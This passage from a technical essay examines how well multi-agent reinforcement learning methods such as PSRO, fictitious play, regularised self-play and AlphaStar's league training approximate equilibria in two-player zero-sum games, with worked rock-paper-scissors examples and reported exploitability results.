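$$e(\sigma_1)=v-\min_{\pi_2}u(\sigma_1,\pi_2)\;\le\;\big(v-u(\sigma_1,\beta_2)\big)+d\;\le\;g+d+\epsilon.$$

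Exploitability is also at least $g-\epsilon$, because the attacker exists. If the developer doesn't know $v$, the same bound holds for the average of the two seats' shortfalls. In that case, $g$ is half the measured duality gap, and $d$ and $\epsilon$ are limits that hold for each seat.

Playing more games shrinks $\epsilon$, and $g$ is measured directly, so the weak point is $d$. In the poker test described earlier, where the attacker missed almost a third of the possible losses, $d$ was 0.72 big blinds over the two seats. The term $d$ can also account for all of an agent's exploitability. In biased rock-paper-scissors with a population of rock and paper, the restricted equilibrium is to always play paper. If the learner doesn't find scissors and returns paper again, $g$ is zero and double oracle stops, although the agent's exploitability is 0.2.

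These errors would be fairly harmless if $d$ had a known limit. Double oracle's stopping argument still works with slightly inexact responses, and when the algorithm stops, neither player can gain more than $d$, assuming exact payoffs. Adding a poor response to the population also does no harm, since adding policies never raises population exploitability. But reinforcement learning provides no such limit. In *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) say that PSRO's usual training procedure isn't guaranteed to find a high-quality response, especially in complex tasks.

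### Why a best response is hard to find

Freezing the opponent turns the game into a single-player problem, but the player still can't see the opponent's cards or which policy the opponent drew. Zhang and Sandholm cite Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1987 proof that solving such problems with hidden state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and nobody knows a fast method for its hardest problems, the PSPACE-complete ones.

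Difficulty is measured here against the length of the program that defines the game. Searching the whole game tree finds a best response in time proportional to the size of the tree, which is practical for a tree with millions of decision points but infeasible for StarCraft. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a particular game may be easy. But it makes a general shortcut unlikely, even for checking an upper limit on what any policy can earn. If every correct limit had a short proof that could be checked quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

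Reinforcement learning can also stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy but a very different policy would do better. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) built test games with this problem in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. To choose a move in a small game, the player must walk across a grid to the square for that move, and it forfeits if it is on none of these squares when time runs out. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, each square is four steps away and the player has exactly four steps. With five options per step, a learner that moves at random follows any particular route once in 625 attempts on average. A learner that has found the route to paper can tie every game against a paper player, while most attempts to walk elsewhere end in a forfeit. Its results may level off there without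 it ever playing scissors.

Lanier and colleagues reduce the problem by starting some training games from positions in recorded play, for example between skilled humans. Under a fixed budget, this lowered exploitability in the games that were hardest to explore. But it also introduced a bias, because changing how often a position comes up changes what a player should believe about its hidden information, which can change the equilibrium. They therefore add an input to the network that indicates which kind of start a game had, and evaluate only its play from normal starts. This reduces the bias, but the method still depends on the recordings covering the important strategies.

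A developer can at least detect some failures with little computation, by testing the saved policies against the same mixture as the new response. If any of them does better than the new response, $d$ is at least the difference. Passing this check proves little, because the better response that training missed may be unlike any policy in the population.

### When fictitious play tolerates approximate responses

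Fictitious play has a theorem that allows inexact responses. Leslie and Collins (2006), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, study processes in which the players' average strategies move according to

$$\sigma^{n+1}\in(1-\alpha_{n+1})\,\sigma^n+\alpha_{n+1}\big(BR_{d_n}(\sigma^n)+M_{n+1}\big).$$

Here $BR_{d_n}$ is the set of responses within $d_n$ of the best, $\alpha_n$ is the weight of the newest response, and $M_n$ is noise that must average out over time. The weights and the errors $d_n$ must both shrink to zero, but the weights must do so slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Ordinary fictitious play has $\alpha_n=1/n$, exact responses and no noise. *A Generalized Extensive-Form Fictitious Play Algorithm* (2023) restates the result that every such process approaches the set of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

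The condition on the errors is necessary. Suppose both players in the biased game have played only rock so far. Against rock, paper earns 0.1 and rock earns 0, so rock is within 0.1 of the best response. An oracle with a constant error of 0.1 may therefore return rock in every round, so the average's exploitability can stay at 0.1. If the error eventually falls below 0.1, the oracle has to return something other than rock.

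This asks for more than most training runs supply. A developer would have to train each response more thoroughly than the last and know that the extra training was reducing the error towards zero. Extra steps don't guarantee that if the network is stuck at a local optimum. If the errors stay constant, the known bounds keep a leftover term. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) proves that after $T$ rounds with errors of at most $d$, no player can gain more than

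$$\frac{T+1}{2T}+\frac d2$$

by deviating, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The first term never falls below one half, even with perfect responses, because the argument makes no use of the players' opposed interests. The bound is therefore nearly useless for judging a zero-sum agent, where the theorem of Leslie and Collins gives convergence to zero if the errors vanish.

### The cost of filling the payoff table

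The remaining error, $\epsilon$, is easier to control but can be expensive. Take a symmetric game that one side always wins, and a population of 900 policies. There are $900\times899/2=404{,}550$ pairs. Hoeffding's inequality says that after $n$ games, the chance of misjudging one pair's win rate by more than 0.02 is at most $2e^{-2n(0.02)^2}$. For all the estimates to be within 0.02 at once with 95% confidence, it is enough that these chances add up to at most 5%:

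$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2\times404{,}550/0.05)}{2\times0.02^2}\approx20{,}750.$$

Filling the table then takes about 8.4 billion games, or roughly 160,000 years of play at ten minutes per game. Adding a policy to a finished table of 900 takes another 19 million games.

Each entry in the table is off by at most 0.02, so the payoff between two mixtures, which is a weighted average of entries, is also off by at most 0.02. The equilibrium that the solver finds in the estimated table therefore gives up at most 0.02 to any mixture of the 900 policies. Even a table with exact entries would not limit how much a policy outside it could win.

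Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate of the number of games needed, because lopsided pairs need fewer and pairs that get no weight in the equilibrium often need only a rough estimate. In practice, developers use far fewer games. The PSRO program that Rudolph and colleagues took from OpenSpiel, a public library of games and algorithms, plays 1,000 games per entry by default. By the same inequality, 1,000 games are enough to estimate a single win rate to within 0.043 with 95% confidence, or all the entries of the 900-policy table to within about 0.09.

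Zhou and colleagues remove the separate step of estimating a payoff table. A learner trains against an opponent that adjusts its mixture of saved policies during training, much as in anytime PSRO, so the training games determine the mixture's weights. On small poker games, they report similar exploitability to earlier PSRO methods in one-fiftieth of the running time and with a tenth of the data. The learner can still fall short of a best response, however.

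### One network in place of a mixture

A developer would usually rather deploy one network than the mixture that the proofs cover. Since the newest policy has no guarantee of its own, imitating the whole mixture is a better idea than keeping only that policy. In a game where players remember everything they have seen, some single policy reproduces a mixture exactly. If policy $\pi_k$ has weight $w_k$, the single policy must play move $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

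$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k(s)},$$

where $\rho_k(s)$ is the probability that $\pi_k$'s own moves lead towards $s$, leaving out chance and the opponent's moves.

The $\rho_k$ terms matter because policies can reach the same situation at different rates. Suppose a player first chooses one of two rooms, the opponent sees the choice, and they play biased rock-paper-scissors if it is the left room. Policy A goes left in 20% of games and then plays rock. Policy B goes left in 50% of games and then plays paper. If the mixture weights A and B equally, a player in the left room is using A with probability $0.2/(0.2+0.5)=2/7$. The correct single policy therefore plays 2/7 rock and 5/7 paper there, with an exploitability of 0.029. Averaging the two policies' moves without the $\rho_k$ terms would give half rock and half paper, with an exploitability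 of 0.05.

A neural network only approximates this policy. If its move probabilities are off by at most $c$ in every situation, it departs from the exact policy in at most a fraction $Hc$ of games, where $H$ is its number of decisions per game. Its win rate against any opponent therefore falls by at most $Hc$. With 100 decisions per game, this bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.02 only if $c$ is at most 0.0002. Training measures only the average error over the situations that came up while the population played itself, and an attacker may steer the game into situations where the approximation is poor.

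Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, builds the imitation into training. Each player has two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the moves the first has made since training began. In training games, a player uses the first network about 10% of the time and the second otherwise, in the default settings Rudolph and colleagues started from. The second network learns from a store of two million past moves, and the program replaces old entries at random so that the store remains an even sample of the whole history. The second network is the deployed agent, so its exploitability includes both the first network's shortfall from a true best response and the error in the imitation. Leslie and Collins's theorem requires that shortfall to go to zero, but nothing in the procedure forces it to.

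### Pulling one policy towards a reference

Regularised self-play trains a single policy against itself and penalises it for moving too far from a reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, the update at each decision is

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

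The first term favors moves with a high estimated payoff $q$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The second term pulls the policy towards the reference $\rho$, which usually plays all moves equally often, and the third keeps each step small. Plain self-play circles the equilibrium, and the pull towards the fixed reference damps that motion.

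With a fixed reference and a constant $\alpha$, the policy settles at a regularised equilibrium, where each player has the best trade-off between payoff and closeness to the reference. In a one-shot game with $n$ moves, neither player can gain more than $\alpha\ln n$ by deviating, because the penalty on any strategy is at most that large. In biased rock-paper-scissors with $\alpha=0.1$, the regularised equilibrium is about 43% rock, 42% paper and 15% scissors. Its exploitability is 0.017, compared with 0.1 for playing each move equally often. With $\alpha=0.01$, the exploitability falls to about 0.004. The bound is weaker in longer games. If the penalty applies at each of 100 decisions with 20 moves each, the same kind of bound at $\alpha=0.01$ is $100\times0.01\times\ln20\approx3$, which is larger than the whole range of payoffs from −1 to 1.

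A developer can remove this remaining bias by gradually reducing $\alpha$ or by moving the reference. R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego agent DeepNash, uses a snapshot of the policy as the reference and replaces it at intervals. Once the policy and its snapshot agree, there is no pull left to bias the result. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, an independent researcher's paper, uses the running average of the policy instead. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, average the network's weights. After each update, the reference weights move a small step towards the current ones:

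$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\tau\,\theta.$$

Averaging a network's weights takes little compute, but it differs from averaging policies, and no theorem guarantees that the averaged network plays a mixture of its earlier versions' policies.

The case for a moving reference is strongest when most moves are bad. A pull towards playing all moves equally keeps pushing the network towards moves that lose outright, such as forfeiting in the grid games. A pull weak enough for the network to stop forfeiting may also be too weak to keep the network mixing. A moving reference drops bad moves as the policy does, but Savcı finds that a reference that lags too far behind pulls the policy back to outdated play and makes it exploitable. In one two-player grid game, R-NaD with a snapshot replaced every 200 updates collapsed this way in 10 of 40 runs, while the running average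 with the same mean lag collapsed in none of 40. Replacing the snapshot every 100 updates removed the difference.

### Exact measurements of trained agents

The 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues are the largest direct comparison of these methods. One of their five games is a version of Liar's Dice, and the other four are tic-tac-toe and 3x3 Hex with hidden moves, in two variants each. All five are far larger than Leduc poker, the usual test for such methods, in which a player can face only 936 situations. The researchers chose seven algorithms:

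- NFSP, for fictitious play
- PSRO, for double oracle
- ESCHER, for counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method that keeps regret low separately at every decision point
- R-NaD
- magnetic mirror descent and two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and PPG

For each algorithm and game, they first tried 50 settings with three runs each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then tested the five best settings with ten new runs each, adding 1,750 runs. The second stage matters because the best of 50 settings probably looks good partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million game steps.

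PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD came close in a few cases, but were usually more exploitable. ESCHER was far behind in every game, and PSRO was well behind in most. In 3x3 Dark Hex, where a deterministic policy can win every game for the first player, some PSRO runs found an equilibrium while others with the same settings did not.

PSRO remained highly exploitable even with longer training for each response. The maximum exploitability in these games is 1, where a best response wins every game from either seat. When Rudolph and colleagues varied the training for each response from 125 to 8,000 games, the median setting had an exploitability between 0.99 and 1 on the four board games, and the setting at the edge of the best tenth had one between 0.72 and 0.80. With 2,500 to 160,000 games per response, the figure for the best tenth rose to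 between 0.88 and 0.97, probably because longer training left time for fewer rounds. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between accurate responses and a large population, although the proofs require both.

Errors in the responses are not the whole explanation, because even a perfect learner would have left fictitious play far from equilibrium on three of the four board games. When the researchers ran fictitious play with exact best responses, its exploitability on those games was still 0.10 to 0.29 after 512 rounds. An exact version of CFR reached about 0.001 or less in the same number of rounds.

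Earlier researchers may have dismissed policy-gradient methods because they gave randomness too little weight. The settings with the lowest average exploitability gave it a weight of 0.05 to 0.2, while common software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. The result calls for caution because Rudolph and colleagues had predicted that policy gradients would win and tuned every method themselves, although they published all the runs. They tested only the original forms of NFSP and PSRO, and early experiments suggested that every method would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The winning methods also remained substantially exploitable. In a check of the team's program, magnetic mirror descent ended with an exploitability of about 0.14 on hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 on one variant of Dark Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that a best response wins 60% of games.

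The two 2026 methods have exact results only on much smaller games. Savcı compared GARIP with other methods on matrix games and two simplified poker games. The exploitabilities in this table are summed over both seats, and each method uses its default settings.

| Method | Random 10×10 matrix game | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARIP | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| R-NaD | 0.094 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
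| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed reference | 0.121 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Fictitious play | 0.028 | 0.043 | not reported |

The default settings used here favour GARIP. With tuning, R-NaD matches it on the matrix games, and Savcı expects that tuning would close much of the gap in poker too. Magnetic mirror descent also ran without gradually weakening the pull, a step it needs to get close to an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the only neural-network test in the table, fictitious play with exact best responses still did better than all three regularised methods.

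Maidment and colleagues compared EMAgnet with PPO pulled towards equal play, giving every method the same tuning budget. On four-card Goofspiel, EMAgnet's final policy had an average exploitability of 0.015 over 24 runs and its averaged reference network 0.007, while two schedules of the older method reached 0.031 and 0.037. On the grid version of Goofspiel, EMAgnet's final policy reached 0.28 and its reference network 0.105, while the older method's two schedules reached 0.68 and 0.43. But a network evidently won't always solve a game just because the game is small. On plain biased rock-paper-scissors, where three equations give the exact equilibrium, every method ended between 0.24 and 0.31, with no significant difference between them.

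### What last-iterate proofs cover

A last-iterate proof shows that the newest policy itself approaches an equilibrium. A developer could then keep only the final network, without storing or imitating a mixture of policies, and training would never call a best-response oracle. Regularised self-play is attractive partly because it has proofs of this kind, but they also hold only under certain conditions.

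With a fixed reference, the policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, which is exploitable by an amount that depends on $\alpha$. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave what they describe as the first such guarantee for a policy-gradient method in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and sequences of moves. The guarantee covers only the best iterate, meaning that at least one of the policies training has produced so far is close to the regularised equilibrium. The theorem doesn't identify which one, so a developer would have to find it by measuring the exploitability of the saved versions, which nobody can do in a large game.

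For GARIP, Savcı proves convergence only from starting points close enough to an equilibrium in which every move has a positive probability. Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture when the pull towards the average is weak, and experiments show that it fails when the pull is strong. With a strong pull in larger matrix games, the policy and its average settled on each other too early and stopped improving at an exploitability of around 0.1. Both had stopped changing, so a developer who checked only for movement would have mistaken this for convergence.

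These proofs also assume that a policy is a table with separate probabilities for each situation. A neural network shares its weights across situations, so an update that improves play in one can worsen it in another. Its payoff estimates come from sampled games, and no theorem covers a large network trained this way.

Stratego is the largest game in which regularised self-play has produced a top agent. In their survey of self-play, Zhang and colleagues put its number of possible states at about $10^{535}$. DeepNash, trained with a version of R-NaD that blends each reference gradually into the next, reached third place among human players on the Gravon website. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, as expecting the agent to do very well at a world championship.

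Sokota and colleagues' 2025 Stratego agent, which beat the game's most decorated human player, combines self-play with search during the game. According to Maidment and colleagues, its designers reduced the regularisation strength over training by a power law, which keeps the policy from giving up randomness too early and still lets it converge more closely late in training. In the version that Maidment and colleagues tested, the strength is proportional to $(1+C\rho)^{-q}$, where $\rho$ is here the fraction of training completed. With $C=100$ and $q=1$, it halves within the first 1% of training and ends at about 1% of its starting value. The fixed-reference theorems assume a constant regularisation strength, and the search changes the policy after training, so neither those theorems nor Savcı's local result applies to the agent that played the matches.

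Straka and colleagues trained the Generals.io agent even more simply, using plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. They found that a moving average of its weights was consistently stronger than the latest network, so they deployed the average. That agrees with several of the exact measurements for EMAgnet, but in Generals.io "stronger" refers to results in play. Measuring the exploitability of either network would require a best response to it, so regularised self-play avoids the unknown $d$ in training but not in evaluation.

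## League training and the conditions of the proofs it drops

Regularised self-play trains a single policy, whereas DeepMind trained a population of agents with different roles for StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported that the resulting agent, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official ladder. They call the method league training and present it as an extension of fictitious play, which they note converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But the extension changes almost every step that the convergence proof relies on, so the proof does not apply to league training.

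### How AlphaStar's league works

In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races, gathers resources, builds a base and trains an army on a partly hidden map. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible actions. Random exploration would almost never find a working plan thousands of steps long, so every agent starts as a network trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players.

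The league trains twelve agents at once and regularly saves frozen copies of them, called players. It had almost 900 players after 44 days. DeepMind intended to deploy only the three main agents, one per race. The other nine are exploiters, which look for weaknesses.

| Role | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play; 50% all saved players; 15% past main exploiters and old main players it can no longer beat | Every $2\times10^9$ steps | Never |
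| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, with some games against their past versions while it is losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after $4\times10^9$ steps | Always |
| League exploiter (6) | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after $2\times10^9$ steps | With probability 25% |

If a main agent has no such exploiters or forgotten players to face, the 15% share goes to self-play. Each agent processed 50,000 steps per second, and at that rate a main agent saved a copy about every 11 hours.

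The league chooses among saved players by prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). If the agent in training beats player $B$ in a fraction $x_B$ of games, it meets $B$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},\qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^h,$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents and a larger exponent $h$ concentrates games on the hardest ones. Suppose the agent beats three players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With $h=1$ it meets them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its PFSP games, and with $h=2$ in 1%, 28% and 71%. Equal sampling would waste games on players the agent always beats. It would also let the agent ignore a rare but strong counter-strategy, since one player among 900 comes up in only about 0.1% of games. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league can use $f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of similar strength.

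Throughout training, the agents are also penalized for departing from the imitation network's move probabilities. In some games, a main agent earns extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as its first 20 units and buildings. In a simplified test, the agent reached an Elo rating of 149 without any human data, 1,020 when it started from the imitation network, 1,400 with the penalty added, and 1,540 with the human strategies as well.

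### What the ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league separately in smaller runs on one map, with both players using the same race. Each run lasted $10^{10}$ steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's full training. The first comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
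| PFSP | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | About 70% |

Agents trained by self-play learned quickly but forgot how to beat some of their older versions. Mixing self-play with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) kept the speed and prevented most of the forgetting. However, an agent that beats all its past versions can still lose to a strategy that none of them used.

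Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. For whole leagues, Vinyals and colleagues report relative population performance, a measure that Balduzzi and colleagues introduced. Let $P$ be the table of win rates of league $A$'s players against league $B$'s. Each side may mix its own players, and the score is $A$'s win rate when both mix optimally:

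$$\text{RPP}(A,B)=\sigma_A^{\top}P\,\sigma_B.$$

Evenly matched leagues score 50%. In the ablation, the league with main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 62%.

This score measures exploitability, as the caption states, but only relative to the players in the other league. In biased rock-paper-scissors, a league containing only paper scores 60% against one containing only rock, but paper has an exploitability of 0.2 and rock 0.1, so the higher-scoring league is more exploitable. A league's exploiters can also raise its score, although DeepMind deployed only the main agents. The main agents' Elo is therefore more relevant to the finished agent, although it also depends on the researchers' choice of test opponents.

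### The league compared with the proofs

| | Fictitious play | Double oracle | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent mixture | Average of all past responses | Equilibrium of the restricted game | PFSP weights plus self-play |
| New policies | Exact best responses | Exact best responses | Networks saved on a schedule or after passing 70% wins |
| What training maximises | Expected payoff | Expected payoff | Wins, with a penalty and rewards based on human play |
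| Strategy covered by the proof, or deployed | Average of all past policies | Mixture over the population | Latest main agent |
| When it stops | Converges in the limit | When no best response gains anything | After 44 days |

The league could have drawn opponents from a mixture covered by a proof. Its coordinator already maintained estimated win rates between the players, and Vinyals and colleagues computed the league's equilibrium from such results. They used that equilibrium only to analyse training and chose opponents with PFSP, which weights each player by how hard it currently is for the agent in training to beat. This weight generally differs both from how often a policy has been a best response and from its weight in the restricted equilibrium.

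The new policies are not best responses either. A main agent saves a copy of itself on a schedule, regardless of what it has learned by then. A main exploiter trains for at most $4\times10^9$ steps before its reset, about 2% of the $1.9\times10^{11}$ steps a main agent takes over the whole run. Any method that uses reinforcement learning has such errors, but the pull towards human play adds an error that more training cannot remove, because even a perfect learner would stop short of the best response.

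Biased rock-paper-scissors shows how much exploitability this pull can hide. In this example, the main agent always plays paper, while human players choose rock and paper 49.5% of the time each and scissors 1%. The exploiter is penalized for departing from human play, with the same kind of penalty as magnetic mirror descent and a strength of 0.1. Its best trade-off between winning and avoiding the penalty is to play scissors in only about 10% of games, which wins 49.5% overall. Without the penalty, it would always play scissors and win 70%. The numbers are only illustrative, but AlphaStar's exploiters had the same kind of incentive to search close to human play, so they may have missed strategies that no human would try.

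For each race, DeepMind entered the latest main agent on the ladder, without any averaging and without giving it a human strategy to follow. This network can randomise at each decision, so it isn't restricted to a fixed plan, but no theorem implies that it randomises in the right proportions. If the newest agent beats every other player in the league, the restricted equilibrium puts all its weight on that agent, so double oracle would have chosen it too. That still gives little assurance, because double oracle's mixture can become more exploitable before it reaches an equilibrium.

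Finally, the league stops without checking whether an opponent could still gain. The 70% threshold decides when to save an exploiter and has no role in ending the run. It would also be a lax test of convergence. In the biased game, the best response to always playing rock wins 60%, and the best response to always playing paper wins exactly 70%. Neither win rate exceeds the threshold, although both strategies are exploitable.

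### Why PFSP can train an agent away from equilibrium

A main agent that has found an equilibrium will not necessarily stay there. Suppose there are three saved players, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. The main agent has reached the equilibrium of 2/7 rock, 4/7 paper and 1/7 scissors, so it wins half its games against each. $f$ therefore has the same value for all three, whichever function the developer chose, and PFSP samples them equally.

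Against this equal mixture, the agent wins 50% of its games at equilibrium, but would win 60% by always playing rock. Training therefore shifts the agent towards rock. Self-play doesn't prevent this, because every move wins half its games against an opponent at equilibrium. With 35% self-play and 65% PFSP, always playing rock would still win 56.5% of games.

To see where the agent ends up, let $x_i$ be its win rate against player $i$. An agent that improves its results against the current PFSP mixture moves in the direction

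$$\sum_i(1-x_i)^h\,\nabla x_i=-\frac{1}{h+1}\,\nabla\sum_i(1-x_i)^{h+1}.$$

With a fixed set of opponents, PFSP therefore minimises the sum of the agent's loss rates, each raised to the power $h+1$. An unexploitable agent minimises its largest loss rate against all possible opponents. The two aims become more similar as $h$ grows, because the largest loss rate then dominates the sum. Vinyals and colleagues likewise describe PFSP as a smooth approximation to max-min optimisation, but the approximation can be poor when $h$ is small.

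| Exponent $h$ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal sampling) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0.087 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.067 |
| 10 | 38% | 53% | 9% | 0.020 |
| 50 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 0.004 |
| Equilibrium | 29% | 57% | 14% | 0 |

The table leaves out self-play. Self-play helps once the agent has moved away from equilibrium, because paper does well against a copy that mostly plays rock. With $h=1$ and 35% self-play, the agent settles at about 68% rock and 32% paper, with an exploitability of 0.068. With 50% self-play, it settles at equal parts rock and paper, with an exploitability of 0.05. The best mixture of rock and paper alone has an exploitability of 0.029.

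A very large exponent would give a guarantee against the saved players. If some strategy wins at least half its games against each of $n$ players, the policy that minimises the sum has a loss rate of at most $\tfrac12n^{1/(h+1)}$ against every one of them. For 900 players, an exponent of about 71 keeps this bound below 55%. But the agent would then meet a player that beats it 55% of the time nearly 900 times as often as one that beats it 50% of the time. Small errors in the estimated win rates would distort the mixture badly, and the guarantee would still not cover any strategy outside the league.

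The example shows that the convergence theorem for fictitious play does not carry over to PFSP. It does not prove that AlphaStar is exploitable, because the result depends on which players the league contains and how many copies it has of each. With two copies of rock, four of paper and one of scissors, PFSP would sample the moves in equilibrium proportions, and the push towards rock would disappear. Exploiters might create such a balance. As the agent drifts towards rock, an exploiter can learn paper, and each saved copy adds weight to paper in later games. Fictitious play corrects itself in much the same way, by counting how often each policy was a best response. But the league also saves periodic copies of the main agents and exploiters that failed to find a good response, and no theorem guarantees that the resulting counts will make PFSP sample in equilibrium proportions.

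### Evidence that AlphaStar became robust

The internal results are nevertheless encouraging. The main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies that the researchers had selected by hand and trained without exploiters. (One chart's caption implies the opposite, but the text and the caption's own conclusion both describe growing robustness.)

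Training showed little sign of cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, the equilibrium over all players put most of its weight on recent ones. One player saved on day 20 stayed in the equilibrium for only five days before newer agents dominated it completely. Vinyals and colleagues also counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, requiring a win rate of at least 70% at each step. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved only main agents. Exploiters outnumber main agents in the league, but not by nearly enough to explain this difference.

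Czarnecki and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AlphaStar, give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. They first prove that games like Go and StarCraft contain enormous cycles. If each player can convey $n$ bits through its moves while both can still win, then any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies occurs somewhere in the game, because two strategies can identify themselves through their early moves and then play out the result the pattern prescribes. Go therefore has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. But strategies that lose on purpose when the pattern requires it are weak, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect such cycles to become much smaller as skill increases.

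Czarnecki and colleagues use a simplified model that divides a game into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, with stronger strategies above it. Self-play only has to beat the latest version, so it can cycle through that layer forever. But if the population holds all three, a new policy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. They prove that a method which keeps adding such policies converges if its population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. This supports PFSP's emphasis on beating everyone in the league, and suggests that a moderate population can be enough once the agents are skilled and the layers are small.

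The argument depends on real games having this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues present that as a hypothesis and, for StarCraft, support it with experiments rather than a proof. Every finite game fits the layered model if one allows a single layer, but the model is then uninformative. The KataGo attacks are a serious difficulty, because a strict layer would have to contain the superhuman program, its attackers and the amateurs who beat those attackers. Even a small cycle at the top can leave an agent exploitable if it uses the wrong mixture of strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may satisfy the requirement to beat a given set of opponents by finding a very weak, highly exploitable strategy, and they cite AlphaStar's exploiters as an example.

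Another possible explanation for the main exploiters' decline is that, as the main agent improves, beating it becomes too hard in the time they have, even if it still has a serious weakness. Each main exploiter starts again from the imitation network and has less than a day to catch up with a main agent that has trained for weeks. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues found that the exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar's method gradually lost the ability to counter the main agent. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the main exploiters from DeepMind's published results, but noted that the league exploiters kept improving despite their resets.

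Huang and colleagues examined DeepMind's published recordings of AlphaStar's games against people and found that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons near the enemy base early in the game. DeepMind reported progress against a set of held-out strategies that included a cannon rush, so improving against one network's version of the rush evidently did not ensure a good defence against a human's version.

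DeepMind's ladder test was not designed to find such weaknesses. Each final agent played 30 games per race from anonymous accounts, against opponents the matchmaking system chose. An earlier test ended after the agent's anonymity broke down at 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The Grandmaster rating is therefore evidence of strength against typical opponents, but not against an opponent who can study the agent and play it repeatedly.

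### What later leagues changed

Later developers mostly tried to make the exploiters stronger or to train them with less compute. Their changes improved win rates in several cases, but none provides an upper bound on exploitability.

TStarBot-X, from the Chinese company Tencent, played one race on one map, and its whole league generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league at this scale, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. Exploiters that went back to the imitation network at each reset could hardly catch up with the main agent in the time available. They therefore trained six versions of the imitation network on human games featuring particular units or strategies, and started some exploiters from these. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the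 main agent, so the search did not have to start over each time. The main agent played 25% of its games in self-play, 60% under ordinary PFSP, and 15% against forgotten players.

After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X had won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against almost all of the league's other 582 players, but not against a few of the most recent exploiters. Such opponents are useful in training because the main agent can learn from them, but their success also means that the run ended with known weaknesses in the agent.

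Tencent's next design, ROA-Star, trained most exploiters to find a particular kind of weakness. Huang and colleagues collected 193 human strategies and tracked how well the main agent performed each one. In 30% of resets, an exploiter started as a copy of the current main agent and practised one of its most successful strategies, to find weaknesses in the main agent's unit control. In 50%, it started from the imitation network and learned a strategy that the main agent performed badly, to find gaps in the main agent's overall plans. The other 20% used AlphaStar's original method. The agents also learned to predict what the opponent was building out of sight and earned rewards for useful scouting.

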